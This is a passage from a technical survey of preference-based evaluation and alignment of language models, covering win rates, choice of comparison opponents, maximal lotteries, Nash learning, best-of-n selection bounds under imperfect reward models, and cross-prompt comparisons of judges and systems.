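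Xing tested whether a single score per model could explain human votes on Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win. The misfit was small, so one score per model predicted the votes almost as well as possible. Because these votes average over many prompts and people, the result doesn't show how well one score fits individual responses to a single prompt.

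### Choosing the opponents

Using the current group of samples as the comparison set takes the least compute, since the developer has already generated them. With one reward model and no ties, the win probabilities of n candidates against the others are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. This always separates the candidates, but the best one gets a 1 even in a bad batch, and the same response can get a different value in another batch.

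Comparing each response with samples from the reference policy gives it a stable percentile but requires sampling more responses. This works well for candidates generated by the reference policy, because their percentiles are spread over the whole range. It works less well for a policy that training has greatly improved, because nearly all of its responses may beat nearly all of the reference policy's.

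A fixed strong model gives every candidate the same opponent and requires only one comparison per prompt. The difficulty is that most candidates lose. Under Bradley–Terry, two candidates with scores of 1 and 0 have these chances of beating a much weaker, a similar and a much stronger opponent:

| Opponent's score | Candidate with score 1 | Candidate with score 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
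| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.245 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The gap between the candidates is the same in every row, but distinguishing them takes far more comparisons when the opponent is much weaker or stronger than both of them.

Munos and colleagues compared 13 trained policies on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The policies beat their shared starting model in 94.3% to 99.0% of comparisons. A policy trained with ordinary RLHF had the highest rate, 99.0%, while one trained with a version of Nash learning had 98.2%. Yet the Nash policy beat the RLHF policy in 59.8% of direct comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment did not compare the training methods fairly, because the two policies learned from different models of human preference. Still, the results show that a policy can do slightly better than another against a weak opponent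 and lose to it in a direct comparison.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the choice of opponent on a larger scale. They used each of 22 language models in turn as the fixed opponent for the others on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark that ranks models against a fixed opponent. They then compared each ranking with one based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, whose ranking ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, whose ranking ordered about 21 pairs differently. Very weak opponents also did badly, and the pattern was similar with four other judges.

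The strongest model was a poor opponent because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts did little to distinguish the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best by this measure. If one model truly does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, detecting this 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false positive takes 617 informative prompts. That requires about 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

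The recommended opponent is similar in ability to the models under comparison, so it has to be replaced as models improve. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative opponents. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair directly takes no more comparisons than using an outside opponent. These recommendations are meant to reproduce the all-pairs ranking, which itself depends on the 22 models in the set. That ranking correlated only moderately with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, at about 0.5.

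### Win rate as the basis for evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath argue from the contents of preference data (prompts, pairs of responses and choices) that every sound evaluation is a form of win rate. A common measure, the share of stored pairs a model ranks correctly, gives weight to responses the model might almost never write. A win rate uses the responses the model writes and, unlike average reward, doesn't depend on an assumption such as Bradley–Terry.

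One objection is that this argument doesn't single out one evaluation. Zhang and Ranganath treat the opponent as the developer's choice, much like the prompts, and acknowledge that different opponents generally lead to different best policies. Among A, B and D, A ranks highest against an opponent that always returns B, while B ranks highest against one that always returns D. Both win rates meet Zhang and Ranganath's requirements.

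Sometimes the decision determines which opponent to use. A developer considering whether to replace a deployed model needs to know how often people prefer the new model to the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using such a natural baseline where one exists, but not drawing conclusions from it about how the other models compare with each other. When someone has to choose among several candidates, there is no natural opponent, so the win rate depends on a choice of comparison set that the preference data can't justify.

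### Policies that no opponent beats

Another approach is to look for a policy that does well against every opponent instead of choosing one in advance. A maximal lottery does this for a fixed list of responses. It is a probability distribution $p^*$ over the list with the best possible worst case:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\, z \sim q}\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big].$$

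Here $q$ is any rival distribution over the same responses. No distribution can guarantee winning more than half the time, since $q$ could be the same distribution, but a maximal lottery guarantees at least half. For a short list of responses, a standard linear program finds a maximal lottery from the table of pairwise win probabilities.

The lottery always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it returns A both before and after D appears. More generally, a new response can change an existing lottery only if it beats that lottery more than half the time.

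When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery mixes responses. Suppose red beats green 60% of the time, green beats blue 60% of the time, and blue beats red 70% of the time. The lottery returns red with probability 25%, green 50% and blue 25%, and wins half its comparisons with each colour. Blue has the highest expected win probability against the other two, 0.55, because of its large margin over red. But a policy that always returned blue would lose most comparisons with one that always returned green.

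Nash learning extends this idea to language models, which can write far too many responses to list. Munos and colleagues first train a preference model to estimate the chance that a person prefers one response to another. The policy being trained and an opponent policy then each write a response to the same prompt. Training makes the first policy's response more likely if its estimated chance of winning is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without that penalty, and with a finite list of responses to the prompt, the target policy is a maximal lottery.

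The opponent has to change as the policy improves. If the policy plays only against its current self, it can circle around the solution, as a rock-paper-scissors player might keep switching to whatever beats the last move. Playing against an average of all past versions avoids this, but storing and sampling from many language models takes a lot of memory and compute. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which uses a blend of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. They prove that if each response's probability can vary freely, the latest policy approaches the solution with an error inversely proportional to the number of updates. In their experiment, giving the reference policy a weight of 12.5% to 37.5% in the blend worked better than playing only the current policy or only the reference.

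A neural network can't vary each probability freely, because the probabilities depend on shared parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses self-play for such policies and finds a possible source of instability. It proposes a proximal-point method to steady the updates by penalising large changes to the policy from one stage of training to the next.

Nash learning has the best worst-case bound on lost utility in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, but without the penalty, even the narrowest majority gets its choice every time when there are only two responses. Kim and colleagues find this weakness in both Nash learning and reward maximisation. In the example of A, B and D, the 40% whose favourite is B always receive the response they rank last. Selecting by expected wins would return B, which nobody ranks last. When preferences form a cycle, however, Munos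 and colleagues show that small changes in the population shift the policy's probabilities only slightly.

Maximal lotteries can also make a response less likely to be selected when it becomes more popular. If another 5% of people come to prefer red to green, and no other comparison changes, the probability of red falls from 25% to about 22%. Red now beats green by a larger margin, so the lottery needs less red to keep green from beating it and more blue to keep red from beating it.

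Near-duplicates remain a problem too. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't change how often a maximal lottery returns an answer, counting all its copies together, but near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. For instance, if 51% of people prefer a lightly edited version of A to the original, and the two do equally well against B and D, all the probability moves to the edited version, but the user still gets essentially the same answer.

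## Choosing the best of n responses

When one reward model scores n responses to one prompt, mean reward and expected win probability select the same response. But the choice of criterion still affects how good best-of-n looks as a method and how many responses are worth generating. Most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first few responses. How much a larger n improves mean reward depends on how far the best scores are above the rest, and one rare mistake by the reward model can outweigh that improvement.

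### What a larger n adds

The n/(n + 1) win rate also follows from percentiles, and this derivation shows how mean reward differs. Suppose that no two responses share a score, and let $u$ be a response's percentile among everything the reference policy could write, as a fraction. The best of n falls below $u$ only if all n responses do, which has probability $u^n$. Its percentile therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$. A response at percentile $u$ beats a fresh response with probability $u$, so

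$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{mean reward} = \int_0^1 q(u) \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the score at percentile $u$. The win rate does not depend on the distribution of scores, but the mean reward does. The table compares three distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Uniform scores have a fixed maximum, normal scores have a thin upper tail, and exponential scores have a longer one. The last three columns give the increase in mean reward over a single response.

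| n | Win rate | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

The distribution of scores hardly matters at n = 4. Increasing n from 16 to 1,000 adds less than 6 percentage points to the win rate in every case, but it adds 0.2 to the mean reward for uniform scores, 1.5 for normal scores and 4.1 for exponential scores.

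The win rate levels off partly because the opponent is a single fresh response. If the opponent is instead the best of a separate batch of m responses, the same symmetry argument gives a win rate of n/(n + m). The best of 2n responses therefore beats the best of a separate batch of n two thirds of the time, whether n is 1 or 500.

### A reward model with one rare mistake

All these figures use the reward model's own scores. To see what can happen to the true reward, suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are faulty. Each has a true reward of −1000, but the reward model scores it above every sound response. The other 99% have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly.

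With n = 4, the batch contains no faulty response with probability $0.99^4 = 0.9606$. Best-of-n then returns the best of four sound responses, which beats a fresh response with probability $0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.802$. Otherwise it returns a faulty response, which can only tie with another faulty one and so wins 0.005 on average. The results are

$$\text{true win rate} = 0.9606 \times 0.802 + 0.0394 \times 0.005 \approx 0.77,$$

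$$\text{mean true reward} = 0.9606 \times 0.8 - 0.0394 \times 1000 \approx -38.6.$$

A perfect reward model would have achieved about 0.80 on both measures, so the mistake lowers the win rate by 3 percentage points and the mean reward by about 39 points.

| n | Chance of returning a faulty response | Proxy win rate | True win rate | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −9.5 |
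| 4 | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.77 | −38.6 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 | −85.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.99 | 0.37 | −633.6 |

The true win rate peaks at n = 9 and is below one half from n = 69 onwards, where a single random response would be the better choice. Mean reward is highest at n = 1 and falls with every additional response. A developer who judges by win rate would generate nine responses, while one who judges by mean reward would not use best-of-n with this reward model. Neither could detect the decline from the proxy win rate, which keeps rising towards 1.

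Other reward model errors produce different curves. Khalaf and colleagues, cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), find four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement. In the example above, one reward model produces two of these patterns, depending on which measure is used.

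The distance from the reference policy also does not show how much damage selection has done. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. Wahi points out that a small change can still concentrate probability on a mistake the reference policy could already make.

### Squared error and pairwise error

To predict how much best-of-n will lose, one needs a measure of how wrong the reward model is. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the average squared difference between them on responses from the reference policy:

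$$\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the chance that the proxy and the true reward order two random responses differently. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the rewards scores the responses equally.

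In the example, the proxy misorders a pair when exactly one of the responses is faulty, so the pairwise error is about $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or 0.02. The pairwise error would be the same if faulty responses had a true reward of −1 instead of −1000, but the squared error would be about 0.04 instead of about 10,000.

Squared error can also be large when selection is perfect. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n then makes no mistakes, although the squared error is the square of that constant. Multiplying every score by 10 also changes the squared error without changing which response is chosen. Sriraman and Block consider this a reason to prefer pairwise error, particularly since reward models are trained on comparisons.

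But a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error either. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which the proxy's errors are small compared with the range of rewards but larger than the differences between typical responses. For example, if true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 and the proxy adds or subtracts 0.02 at random, the squared error is 0.0004, yet the proxy misorders a quarter of all pairs. These mistakes can lower the win rate considerably, but they can't lower the mean reward by more than 0.01.

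### Loss in mean reward

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better policy $\pi^*$ and ask how far its mean true reward falls short. The answer depends on coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the responses that $\pi^*$ would return:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ draws at random from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, it makes each of them 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A high value means that good responses are rare. With rewards between 0 and $R$, and n large enough relative to C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

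$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon_{\text{sq}})}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}.$$

The fraction on the left accounts for the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as what $\pi^*$ would return, and it shrinks as n grows. The square root accounts for reward hacking, and it grows with n. A reward model that overrates 1% of responses by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly has a mean squared error of only 0.0025. If those overrated responses have the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time. At n = 100, the square root is 0.5, the same amount by which the model overrates those responses.

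Changing n to reduce one term increases the other. If $R = 1$, $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}} = 0.01$, and we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the terms balance at n ≈ 137, where each is about 0.12. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better than a quarter of $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}$, or 0.01 in this example. They also give an algorithm that uses a form of pessimistic scoring and comes within a constant factor of this limit.

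The gap widens as reward models improve. The best guarantee for best-of-n shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, while the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}$. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves the best-of-n guarantee by a factor of only 100. A better proof could not improve this rate, because for every n there is a case in which best-of-n loses about this much. Huang and colleagues call best-of-n suboptimal in this sense.

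They find an exception when $\pi^*$ makes no response more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The risk of finding no good response then shrinks exponentially, like $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, so a moderate n is enough, which limits reward hacking. The loss is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}$, again ignoring a logarithmic factor. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the ideal policy makes every right answer more likely by the same factor, so $C_\infty$ equals C and a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly optimal. For graded rewards, $C_\infty$ can be far larger than C, in which case this bound is of little use.

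### Loss in win rate

Sriraman and Block ask the same question about the true win rate against the reference policy. In place of C they use the excess of $\pi^*$ over a cap M:

$$E_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M,\; 0\right)\right].$$

This is the share of $\pi^*$'s probability that would be lost if no response could become more than M times as likely as under the reference policy. For a policy that draws from the best 1%, the excess is 0.9 at M = 10, 0.5 at M = 50 and 0 from M = 100. The shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most a constant times

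$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + E_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The part with $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the loss from reward hacking. The density $nu^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, and disagreements between the proxy and the true reward can become at most $n$ times as common. Each disagreement loses at most one win, however bad the response is, so no square root appears. The excess term is the loss from drawing too few responses to match $\pi^*$.

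The logarithm comes from an intermediate step in the proof, which imagines a rule that tries to imitate $\pi^*$, capped at M, by accepting or rejecting the n responses one at a time. This rule fails to accept any response with a probability that shrinks like $e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-n always returns the highest proxy score in the batch, so by the proxy it does at least as well as the imitation. Adding the costs of switching between true and proxy rewards gives, for any M,

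$$\text{loss in win rate} \;\leq\; E_M + (M+n)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \tfrac12 e^{-n/M}.$$

Setting $M = n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ makes the exponential equal to $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ and leads to the bound above.

This version has no hidden constant, so one can apply it to the faulty responses. Let $\pi^*$ draw from the truly best 10% of responses, which gives it a win rate of 0.95, and take M = 10, which makes the excess 0. For n = 9, the upper bound on the loss is 0.58, but the actual loss is 0.13. For n = 100, the bound is 2.2, which is no restriction because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The actual loss is 0.58. Such bounds have to hold for every possible reward model with the same pairwise error, including much worse ones. They show how the loss grows with n and with the error, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to generate 9 responses or 20.

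Sriraman and Block call best-of-n optimal because they also prove that every method can lose at least a constant times

$$\inf_M \big\{ M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M \big\}.$$

Here $M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the loss from trusting the proxy enough to make some responses M times as likely, and $E_M$ is the loss from not making any response more likely than that. The infimum gives the best balance between the two. The proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score, so the scores can't reveal a small set of better responses. Suppose this set has probability 1% under the reference policy and $\pi^*$ returns a response from it 20% of the time. For any selection method, one can choose the set so that the method returns a response from it at most 2% of the time, which puts the method's win rate at least 9 percentage points below that of $\pi^*$. With a well-chosen n,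 best-of-n achieves this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, which is 4.6 at a pairwise error of 1%.

The two results are compatible. In the worst cases for mean reward, the proxy badly misjudges a few rare responses, which hardly affects the win rate. Alongside their optimality result, Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards are unbounded, the loss in mean reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error and the excess both approach zero. In the example, replacing −1000 with −1,000,000 would make the loss much larger without changing any comparison.

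### Choosing at random from the top 1/M

In best-of-n, generating more responses always means selecting more aggressively. Sriraman and Block separate the two by generating n responses, keeping the best $\lceil n/M \rceil$ by proxy score and returning one of these at random. With M = 10 and n = 100, the method returns one of the top ten. If n is no larger than M, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

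For large n, the returned response has a percentile spread evenly between 1 − 1/M and 1, so the proxy win rate is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2M}.$$

For a finite batch it is exactly $1 - (k+1)/(2(n+1))$, where k is the number of responses kept. When k = 1, this equals n/(n + 1), as it should. With M = 10, the formula gives 0.946 for n = 100, close to the limit of 0.95.

The loss in true win rate is at most a constant times

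$$E_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1n.$$

The excess comes from staying within the cap. The reward hacking term is now $M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ instead of $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, because the method makes no response more than M times as likely, however many it generates. The last term is the error from locating the top 1/M in a finite batch. Generating more responses can therefore only improve the guarantee.

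In the example with faulty responses and M = 10, the top tenth by proxy score consists of the 1% that are faulty and the best 9% of the rest. The method returns a faulty response about 10% of the time, and its true win rate is about 0.86 for all n ≥ 100. Best-of-n's true win rate never exceeds 0.82 and has fallen to 0.37 by n = 100. But the capped method's mean reward is about −99, compared with −9.5 for a single random response. The cap limits how much selection increases the share of faulty responses, but even a small increase reduces the mean reward when each faulty response lowers the reward by 1,000 points.

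Like the best n, the best M is hard to choose because it depends on an unknown error. Sriraman and Block therefore expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where nobody needs performance to hold up as n grows. They also show that the cautious algorithm of Huang and colleagues can lose many times more win rate than top-1/M selection. That algorithm raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so a faulty response with an unusually high score gets too much probability.

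### A different opponent

Developers often measure win rate against a fixed strong model instead of the reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend their results to any opponent that is at most L times as likely as the reference policy to write any given response. The reward-hacking term for best-of-n becomes L times as large, because the pairs the reward model gets wrong may come up to L times as often. For example, L = 8 if the opponent is the best of 8 responses from the reference policy.

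For top-1/M selection, the bound becomes

$$L\,E_M + L\,M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \sqrt{M/n}.$$

The last term shrinks more slowly than 1/n because the opponent's responses may cluster around the cut-off score, where a small error in the cut-off changes many results. With M = 10, reducing this term to 0.05 takes 4,000 responses, whereas 1/n reaches 0.05 with only 20.

A separate language model is a harder case because it may regularly write long answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, making L so large that the bound is vacuous. Sriraman and Block make this objection to $C_\infty$, which they think is unlikely to be small for long responses with graded rewards. The objection also applies to L, and they leave open whether the analysis needs it.

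### Which measure suits which use

Win rate suits uses in which people compare responses and a bad one does little more harm than a mediocre one. If someone asks for a draft email and can discard it, a terrible draft and a dull one have much the same result. Win rate also suits cases where the only evidence is comparisons. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody has observed one.

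Mean reward suits uses in which results have a natural unit and add up, such as money, hours of work or damage. If 1% of a coding assistant's responses would delete a customer's files, a high win rate for the rest doesn't make up for the damage. The developer has to measure that damage separately, because comparisons between responses don't include it.

When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and mean reward rank methods in the same order. The win rate against the reference policy is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% raises the win rate from 50% to 60%.

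Both theories assume that each response has one true reward, so they don't account for disagreement among annotators. In the college-admissions example, a reward model that learns the Borda order perfectly has zero pairwise error if the true reward is the Borda score, but misorders every pair of different responses if the true reward is mean utility. A developer therefore has to decide how to combine people's preferences before either kind of error has a definite value.

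### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with their cautious algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and drew smaller batches from these. On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of four reward models, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score kept rising. The cautious algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

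The next table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists the lift for best-of-n with n = 8,192, then for the cautious algorithm. The reward models are ordered by size, from 1.4 billion parameters on the left to 7 billion on the right.

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
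| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The reported uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-n did worse than a single response. The comparison also favours the cautious algorithm, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as support for best-of-n. In their view, it mostly did better, or needed fewer responses, when n was well chosen.

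These results confirm that a large n can cause reward hacking, but they don't show which theory is right. Every answer was either right or wrong, and both theories predict that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case. Sriraman and Block give a mathematical argument without measurements. Testing the theories against each other would require graded true rewards, with both methods tuned and scored by mean reward as well as by win rate. Huang and colleagues suggest grading whole mathematical proofs instead of final answers, since they expect $C_\infty$ to be much larger than C there.

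## Comparing responses and systems across prompts

Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Developers compare across prompts when they test two systems on a set of questions, filter a large collection of responses, or check how closely a judge's scores follow human ratings. The prompt is then the context they average over, but training on comparisons doesn't directly teach the reward model to score responses to different prompts on the same scale.

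### Prompt offsets

Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt, and define a second reward model by

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

Two reward models that differ only by a prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ have the same Bradley–Terry loss, best-of-n choices and win probabilities, because the offset cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. They can still rank responses to different prompts differently.

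Offsets can distort a comparison of raw means when systems answer different prompts. Suppose system Q would score 1 point higher than system P on any prompt, but the reward model adds 3 points to every answer about cooking. If cooking makes up 80% of the prompts that P answers and 20% of those that Q answers, the offset raises P's mean by 2.4 and Q's by 0.6. P then leads by 0.8, although Q would give the better answer to any prompt. If both systems answer the same prompts, the offset raises both means equally and Q leads by 1.

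In practice, scores do follow a pattern across prompts. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. They predicted each prompt's average score from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. With one of their reward models, a linear formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores on new prompts, depending on the language model. They guess that reward models learn a single scale because their training data contain many prompts with few responses each. But a predictable average may not reflect quality, since the 3 extra points for cooking would be easy to predict too.

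Asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts would help determine the offsets, and Sun and colleagues point out that the theory allows this. They show that, if scores are normally distributed, the score gaps between responses tend to be larger across prompts than within one, which should make annotators' choices more reliable. If prompt averages vary as much as responses to a single prompt do, the typical gap is about 41% larger. However, an annotator who prefers a good poem to a mediocre proof may be judging the tasks as well as the answers.

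Computing win probabilities within each prompt removes the offset completely, but it also removes real differences in response quality between prompts. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true qualities of 4.0, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0, and four responses to another have 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The best response to each prompt has a win probability of 0.875, although even the worst response to the first prompt is better than the best response to the second. Keeping the four responses with the highest win probabilities takes two from each prompt, with an average quality of 2.83, whereas the four best responses all come from the first prompt and average 3.55.

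### Two systems on the same prompts

Mean reward and win rate can disagree about two systems even when both answer the same prompts and offsets cancel. Suppose X outscores Y by 0.1 on nine prompts, and Y outscores X by 5 on the tenth. X has a win rate of 0.9, but its mean lead is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 - 5}{10} = -0.41.$$

X would have the higher mean reward if it lost the tenth prompt by less than 0.9. The size of that loss does not affect the win rate.

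The ten prompts also give stronger evidence about the win rate than about the mean. If X and Y were equally likely to win each prompt, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The mean difference has a standard error of about 0.5, so the observed −0.41 is compatible with no true difference.

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, recommend counting wins in such comparisons. They reanalysed 296 evaluations of language systems on tasks such as translation and summarisation, using the mean, the median and Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the wins on each example. In about 30% of the evaluations, the choice of method changed which system came first. They argue that anyone who trusts the mean over the wins must believe that the better system does worse on most examples, and that someone who believes this should improve the test instead.

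This argument assumes that the better system is the one that usually does better. If the scores measure hours of work saved, a system can save slightly less time than another on nine tasks but be more useful overall because it saves much more on the tenth. Peyrard and colleagues' simulations also favour counting wins, but Peyrard and colleagues treat outliers as noise that obscures each system's underlying strength.

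With three or more systems, wins across prompts can form a cycle even if a single reward model scores every response. Suppose that on the same three prompts, the first system scores 1, 2, 3; the second scores 2, 3, 1; and the third scores 3, 1, 2. The second system beats the first on two prompts, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. All three have the same mean reward and the same expected win probability against the others.

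When each answer is either right or wrong, no single prompt can produce an unusually large lead, and win rate again gives the same order as accuracy. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 language models, which answered each question on four mathematics benchmarks 80 times. On average, a method ordered about four to six of the 190 pairs of models differently from mean accuracy, and 19 to 34 methods matched its order exactly. The largest differences came from a few voting rules and from methods that weight questions by difficulty. Using one answer per question instead of 80 changed the ranking more, even with the best methods.

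### Overall agreement and choices within a prompt

A judge's scores can correlate well with human ratings because they track which prompts tend to get good answers, even if they barely distinguish between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels supplied with the data.

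The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47 over all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Differences within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

Selecting the highest-scoring response captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would make over a random choice. In an illustration from the paper, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gives 0.90, so capturing 21% of that improvement would give about 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

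One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs within a prompt tied. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot break these ties. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain captured hardly changed.

Asking a judge to compare two responses directly produces far fewer ties. Landesberg tested this in several ways:

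| Test | Judge | Gain captured with separate scores | Gain captured with pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, 100 prompts, every pair | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts, every pair | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the first test, pairwise judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and nearly tripled the gain. That test included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, which raised the figures. In the two tests that compared every pair among four responses, pairwise judging captured less of the gain than separate scores and used more than twice as many tokens. Those tests were small, and GPT-5's separate scores did far better in the last one than in the main study, so the results may depend heavily on the sample. Pairwise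 judging breaks ties, but these tests don't establish that it improves best-of-4 selection.

All five judges that Landesberg compared on a sample of 500 prompts had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69.4% of the gain.

### Filtering a dataset across prompts

Information about the average quality of responses to a prompt can help when filtering a dataset, but it is irrelevant when choosing one response to that prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests reward models by pooling responses to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores and measuring the average quality of those kept. Its main experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

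They trained reward models on these ratings to see whether learning each prompt's average improves the selection. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its rating, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors. The mean squared error has two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac1n\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^2.$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses and, like the Bradley–Terry loss, ignores any offset. The second measures the error in the prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models on both parts and others on the first part alone. They used four responses to each of 5,239 prompts, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs within a prompt that the model orders correctly.

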